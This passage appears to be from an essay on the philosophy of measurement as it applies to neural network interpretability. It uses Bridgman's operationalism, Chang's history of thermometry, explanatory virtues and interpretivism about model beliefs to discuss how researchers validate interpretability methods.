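Definitions of the construct can differ too. In *AI Operationalism*, a paper about machine learning estimates of poverty, Mussgnug argues that no single notion of poverty is correct everywhere. Being poor in Berlin is different from being poor in sub-Saharan Africa, and a long-term plan has to consider different aspects of poverty than a short-term intervention does. Two surveys that define poverty differently can both be right even if they report different rates for the same town.

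Finally, a result can depend on which explanations the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues looked for two equalities in the third layer of a small network. They mostly failed to find them with linear alignment maps but found them with nonlinear maps, using the same network, task and scoring rule.

### Relative to a frame, but still objective

Velocity is a counterexample to the sceptical argument that there is no fact about a property if different frameworks give different results for it. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second through a train moving at 20. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 21 relative to the track. No experiment could show which is her real velocity, because velocity is always relative to a reference frame. But she does move at 1 metre per second relative to the train, and anyone who measures 3 in that frame has made a mistake.

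The example shows that the argument is invalid, but not that every framework-dependent result is objective. Velocity has two features that another measurement might lack. First, a measurement can be wrong within its frame. Second, a rule connects the frames, so an observer on the platform can add the train's velocity to work out what observers in both frames will find. If any result counted as correct within its own framework, or if nobody could say how two frameworks' results were related, the comparison with velocity would be much weaker.

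A definition can play the part of a frame. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman pointed out that a driver could measure velocity by dividing the distance on the milestones by the time on the car's own clock. Moving clocks run slow, according to special relativity, so if *v* is the ordinary velocity and *c* is the speed of light, the driver gets

*w* = *v* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

When *v* is 60 per cent of the speed of light, *w* is 0.75*c*, and it grows without limit as *v* approaches *c*. The two definitions give almost the same value for any real car. At higher speeds they differ, but each still gives a definite answer. Likewise, the rate at which a model mentions a hint can differ from the rate at which it depends on the hint, and both rates can be definite.

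Velocity depends on the reference frame, but two speedometers can also disagree because they are broken. Anyone who defends a measurement by comparing it with velocity first has to show that the disagreement comes from the definition or the allowed explanations, and not from a faulty instrument.

### Bridgman's operationalism

Bridgman held that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations", a view called operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects this view with his experiments at Harvard, where he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him and had to invent new gauges because the existing ones broke down. Under operationalism, length measured with a ruler and distance measured by timing a light signal are two different concepts. If the methods agree wherever both work, scientists may keep one name for both concepts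 for convenience.

The view has some appeal in machine learning, where small details of a procedure can change a score. Bridgman wondered whether someone measuring a moving streetcar should jump on from behind with the ruler or let the car pick them up in front. A tester faces the same kind of question when deciding what a model may remember between moves of a game.

But operationalism makes validity trivial. If a test defines its concept, the test is valid by definition. The 100 leaked sums would be a perfect test of whether a model can add, because "can add" would just mean getting those sums right.

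The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that a new concept for every procedure would leave science with endless unconnected concepts. Under a strict rule of one concept per procedure, the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 would test two different abilities, and another harness would test a third.

It is also unclear what counts as an operation, since every measurement includes some counting and calculation. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that the view excludes almost nothing if such mental steps count, and too much if only laboratory procedures do. Bridgman later said that his statement about meaning was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

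Mussgnug argues that some machine learning researchers still equate a concept with its measure, and that doing so can serve a purpose. His main example is a 2015 study in which Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues estimated wealth in Rwanda from phone records. They asked about 900 phone users about their possessions, combined the answers into an index, and trained a model to predict the index from call records. The model's estimates for districts had a correlation of 0.916 with a wealth index from an established household survey. This is strong evidence that the model predicts the index, but the study describes the model as predicting poverty and hardly discusses whether the index suits the policies it is meant to inform. According to Mussgnug, calling the index "poverty" makes the predictions seem relevant to policy before anyone has shown that they are. Naming a benchmark after an ability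 can similarly make its scores seem to measure that ability before anyone has shown that they do.

Psychologists later adopted a milder version, in which an operational definition is a provisional statement of what a researcher accepts as signs of the concept. The researcher can later discover that the signs were poor. This version keeps Bridgman's best point, that researchers have to show that two procedures measure the same thing.

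### Checking a thermometer before anyone understands temperature

To read a temperature T from the height *h* of a liquid in a tube, a scientist needs a function T = *f*(*h*). The easy way to define *f* is to mark the height in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divide the space between them evenly. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. To test this, she would have to compare heights with known temperatures, which already requires a thermometer she can trust.

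The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It is a case of the coordination problem, which is how to connect a quantity in a theory with a procedure for measuring it when the theory and the procedure each seem to depend on the other. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, reproduces his comparison of three liquids:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
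|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

An operationalist would say each liquid defines its own kind of temperature. A conventionalist would choose one liquid as the standard, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist thinks at most one of the three liquids measures temperature correctly, and has to find out which, if any, does.

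In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without needing to know the true temperature. If a type of thermometer tracks a single quantity, two thermometers of that type should agree at every temperature, even if they are made of different kinds of glass. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures, and air thermometers did better. That was a good reason not to use mercury as the standard, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were correct. Žliobaitė's requirement of measurement stability is much the same idea, and researchers apply it when they compare sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds.

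Agreement between different types of instrument can also support a measurement. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, but others had trouble reproducing his clay. His critics used the time an object took to cool, or the expansion of air. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, judged that each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement is evidence because an error in a cooling experiment is unlikely to produce the same wrong number as an error in an air thermometer. It would be weaker evidence if the methods shared a fault.

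Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they can't fully justify, build a better one from it, and then use the second to correct the first. Chang and Barwich (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that all measurement develops this way, including tests of people's sense of smell. They also distinguish coordination from standardisation. A shared harness, for example, standardises a benchmark by making different companies' scores comparable, but it doesn't show which ability the scores measure.

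### Does a trained model have a freezing point?

A network with random weights is the closest equivalent to freezing water, which serves as a fixed point for calibrating thermometers. An instrument should find no learned mechanism in such a network. For a second fixed point, researchers can use networks they built with known mechanisms, or artificial activations in which they planted features, and the instrument should recover those mechanisms or features.

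Neither kind of fixed point is simple to use. Even for thermometers, choosing fixed points took complicated empirical work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. For instance, water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. For a network, the zero depends on what the researcher randomises. The place-name probes for Pythia scored well above guessing on networks with trained embeddings and random layers, so a researcher has to specify whether the zero includes trained embeddings.

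A measurement method can also succeed at fixed points but do poorly elsewhere. The three thermometers agree exactly at 0 and 100 degrees but differ by up to 24 degrees in between. Similarly, TopK autoencoders recovered almost all the planted features when every feature was equally common, but fewer than half when most were rare.

A language model may lie outside the range of the fixed points, because it is far larger than any network whose mechanism researchers know completely. Using an instrument on one is then more like using a pressure gauge beyond its tested range. When Bridgman extended measurement to a new range, he required the old and new methods to agree where both worked. Interpretability researchers could similarly check a fast search for circuits against an exhaustive search in tiny networks, then check a third method against the fast search in somewhat larger ones. Errors could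 still build up from one method to the next, but researchers could test each step.

### Fixing the question first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers specify an interpretability task before they look for an explanation. A task has three parts: a collection of questions about the network (which the paper calls queries), a class of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. If *e* is an explanation, its total error is

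L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. Familiar methods fit this scheme:

| Method | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear maps | Wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output? | Parts of the network, with the rest ablated | Difference in output probabilities |
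| Interchange intervention accuracy | What is the output after a swap? | Ways of locating an algorithm's variables in the network | Wrong outputs |

The paper says that no task is correct for every purpose, but that once someone has chosen a task, finding the best explanation is an "objective inference problem". The answer then depends on the network, and the researcher can get it wrong.

Suppose that explanation A has an error of 0.02 on questions about ordinary outputs and 0.30 on questions about interventions, and that explanation B has errors of 0.06 and 0.10. If a share *w* of the questions concerns interventions, then

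L(A) = 0.02 + 0.28*w*

L(B) = 0.06 + 0.04*w*

The errors are equal at *w* = 1/6. Someone who devotes less than a sixth of the questions to interventions should prefer A, someone who devotes more should prefer B, and neither is mistaken. A reader with another purpose can insert a different *w*, much as an observer on a platform can convert a velocity, but only if they publish the errors for each kind of question and not just the total.

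### Adding questions and excluding explanations

Researchers can't make just any explanation win by choosing their questions. Let Z(Q) be the set of admissible explanations that answer every question in Q correctly. An explanation that answers all the questions in a larger set also answers those in a smaller one, so adding questions can remove members from Z(Q) but never add any. If two researchers use question sets Q₁ and Q₂, then

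Z(Q₁ and Q₂ together) = the explanations in both Z(Q₁) and Z(Q₂)

If some admissible explanation answers every question correctly, it is in both researchers' sets, so they can pool their questions without ruling it out. They may still end up with several explanations, but they can't reach contradictory conclusions that are both correct.

This guarantee requires an exact explanation. Neither A nor B in the example is exact, and adding questions about interventions reverses their order. A complete copy of the network would always be exact, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network better. So the guarantee is strongest for tiny networks, where a short explanation can be exact, and weaker for language models, where a useful explanation will usually leave some error.

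Restricting the admissible explanations is easier to abuse. Suppose 20 explanations fit perfectly and a researcher allows only her favourite. The task now has a unique answer with zero error, and readers can't tell from the score that the other 19 fit equally well. If her favourite has an error of 0.10 and an excluded rival has 0.01, readers may be warned by the higher error, but they still won't know about the rival. Méloux and colleagues accept that their scheme doesn't prevent this. They ask researchers to report the restriction so that readers can treat it as an assumption, not a finding. Critics can then also repeat the analysis with a larger set of explanations.

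### What would make one algorithm the real one?

Realists about mechanisms hold that a network implements a particular algorithm regardless of anyone's purposes. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version of this view, a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the structures it has learned. They call the ideal statement of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. They count a researcher's explanation as faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer; matching the outputs is not enough.

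For example, a network that outputs (*a* + *b*)² might add the numbers and square the result, or it might compute *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*². For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, both procedures give 25. The first has 5 as an intermediate value and the second has 4, 12 and 9. A realist thinks there is a fact about which of these values the network computes.

Méloux and colleagues point out, without rejecting realism, that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. This requirement is called identifiability. It isn't enough by itself, because an explanation can be unique and false. For example, the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) lie on the curve *y* = *x*². If a researcher allows only straight lines, there is exactly one best line, *y* = 2/3, and it misses every point. The large error here shows that something is wrong. When the error is small, a realist also needs some reason to think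 that the explanations being considered include the true one.

She also needs a limit on how an explanation may match the activations. To find out whether a network computes 5 on the way to 25, she has to find the 5 in its activations, and with a flexible enough map she could find it even in a network that never adds the numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition has the same problem, because "closely match" also requires a way to compare an algorithm's steps with activations.

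In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there has to be one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a step in one mechanism and explain the firing itself by another, the opening and closing of ion channels, without calling either description the true one. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's goal. So when a larger dictionary splits one latent into several, the researcher may have found a finer level of description, and neither dictionary has to be wrong.

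This is convincing for the base64 latent, because separate latents for letters and digits fit inside the broader one. It helps less with two algorithms that predict different outputs for the same swap, since they can't both be right. A realist can accept many levels of description and still hold that some explanations at each level are false.

### Choosing by simplicity

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop such criteria, called explanatory virtues, in a companion paper. They connect explanation with compression, because someone who understands a set of observations can replace them with a shorter description that predicts new ones.

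One way to favor simpler explanations is to give an explanation of length *k* bits a prior probability proportional to 2^−*k*. A 20-bit explanation then starts with odds of 2³ = 8 to 1 over a 23-bit one. If both fit the evidence equally well, the odds stay at 8 to 1, so the preference for the shorter explanation comes entirely from the prior and is only as good as the reasons for choosing that prior.

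Those reasons might be good, since a rule that covers many cases often generalises better than a list of exceptions, and training may favour such rules. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. In those cases the simplest explanation that roughly fits would describe a tidier network than the real one. An explanation's length also depends on the language it is written in. "Subtract and check the sign" is short if the language has a word for subtraction and much longer if it doesn't.

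A preference for simplicity also can't help researchers choose between equally simple explanations, such as the two single-pathway circuits. Researchers could test the preference on networks whose algorithms they know, by counting how often the simplest explanation that fits is the correct one. The result would be evidence about networks of that kind, and researchers would still have to justify extending it to language models.

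### When prediction and control are the goal

A pragmatist judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict or control the network. Engineers judge many models this way, and it makes some disputes unnecessary. If shifting a chatbot's activations along a direction reliably makes it more polite, a company may not care whether the chatbot normally uses that direction to be polite.

But useless explanations can succeed by chance. Suppose a researcher tries 100 directions, tests each on 10 prompts, and calls a test a success if the answer becomes more polite. If a direction has no effect and each answer is equally likely to seem more or less polite, the probability of at least 9 successes is

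(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.011

With 100 independent directions, the chance that at least one does this well is 1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰, or about 66 per cent. If one does, the researcher has a direction that appears to work 90 per cent of the time but has no real effect. Testing it on new prompts would usually reveal this. She should also compare it with random directions of the same size, because a large enough change to the activations may affect politeness whatever its direction. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that a test of usefulness without such a comparison can also produce a spurious finding, like the dead salmon.

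Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron controls whether the translation is masculine. A researcher could say that the neuron detects doctors, which would make the system biased, or that it detects men, which would not. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions on data like the training data, but conditions may change.

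The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the text mentions a male teacher or a female doctor. A pragmatist who only cares about familiar text can use either description, but one who wants to predict what the system will do with new text has to find out which is right. The wider the range of uses, the more the pragmatist needs the same experiments as the realist. A pragmatist also has good reason to want claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, as Lee and colleagues ask.

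### Beliefs and the best interpretation

Claims about a model's beliefs or goals rely on another theory. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined someone who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson had posed the problem a year earlier, but allowed the interpreter to use only the person's behaviour. Chalmers describes a version for AI in which the interpreter starts from computational facts, such as the weights, activations, inputs and outputs, along with relevant facts about the environment.

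Interpretivists think that for a system to have a belief is just for the best interpretation of the system to include that belief. Chalmers treats this as one theory among several. He groups it with theories based on how a system uses a state, and contrasts these with theories based on what information the state carries. He notes that use-based theories often leave the content of a belief partly indeterminate.

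Two interpretations can assign an agent different beliefs and values but predict the same choices. Suppose an agent must choose between a bet that pays *x* dollars if it rains and one that pays *y* dollars if it stays dry. On one interpretation, the agent thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and values a dollar equally in either case, so it will choose the rain bet when 0.8*x* > 0.2*y*. On another, it thinks the chance is 0.5 but values a dollar four times as much when it rains, so it will choose the rain bet when 0.5 × 4*x* > 0.5*y*. Both conditions reduce to 4*x* > *y*, so no bet of this kind can distinguish the two interpretations.

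But some interpretations can be ruled out because they lead to wrong predictions about the agent's choices, such as the interpretation that it thinks the chance of rain is 0.1 and values all dollars equally. Looking inside the agent may rule out more, for instance if an experimenter can find and edit its estimate of rain. Chalmers reports that theories of content increasingly combine information and use, which suits interpretability research because researchers can both read activations and change them.

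He also discusses an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also told people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt said that Rome has a tower and asked the model to complete its name, the model didn't produce "Eiffel Tower". An interpreter who asked only questions that named the tower would attribute a changed belief that the wider evidence doesn't fully support. If no ordinary belief fits all the answers, an interpretivist can say that the model has only part of what people have when they believe something. Further questions could still refute that claim.

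### Measurement relative to an observer

In *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation*, Reynolds (2026) treats interpretation as measurement relative to an observer. The observer has limited access to a system, a question to ask, a way of ranking the permissible answers, and a medium for expressing the result. Reynolds doesn't claim to have tested the theory empirically.

Its most useful rule for this purpose concerns what an observer can identify. Let R(*x*) be what the observer can read about a state *x*, and φ(*x*) what she wants to know. She can determine φ if and only if it has the same value for all the states that R can't tell apart:

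if R(*x*) = R(*x*′), then φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)

Suppose a model processes the name of a French town and a probe reveals only the country. Paris and Lyon give the same reading, so the observer can tell that the town is in France but not how far north it is, because Paris is at 48.9 degrees and Lyon at 45.8. Reynolds would have her report a range of possible latitudes unless further information narrows it.

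A safety team might treat the translation neuron as biased because missing a bias would be worse than a false alarm. That can be sensible, but it isn't evidence that the neuron detects doctors. Reynolds separates the answers that the evidence supports from the answer that the observer prefers.

A result can be relative to an observer in this sense without being subjective. Anyone with the same probe and assumptions should get the same range. A better probe, which reveals the region as well as the country, gives a narrower range inside the first one. If one observer concludes that the town lies between 43 and 46 degrees north and another concludes that it lies between 48 and 50, at least one of them is wrong, even if they used different probes.
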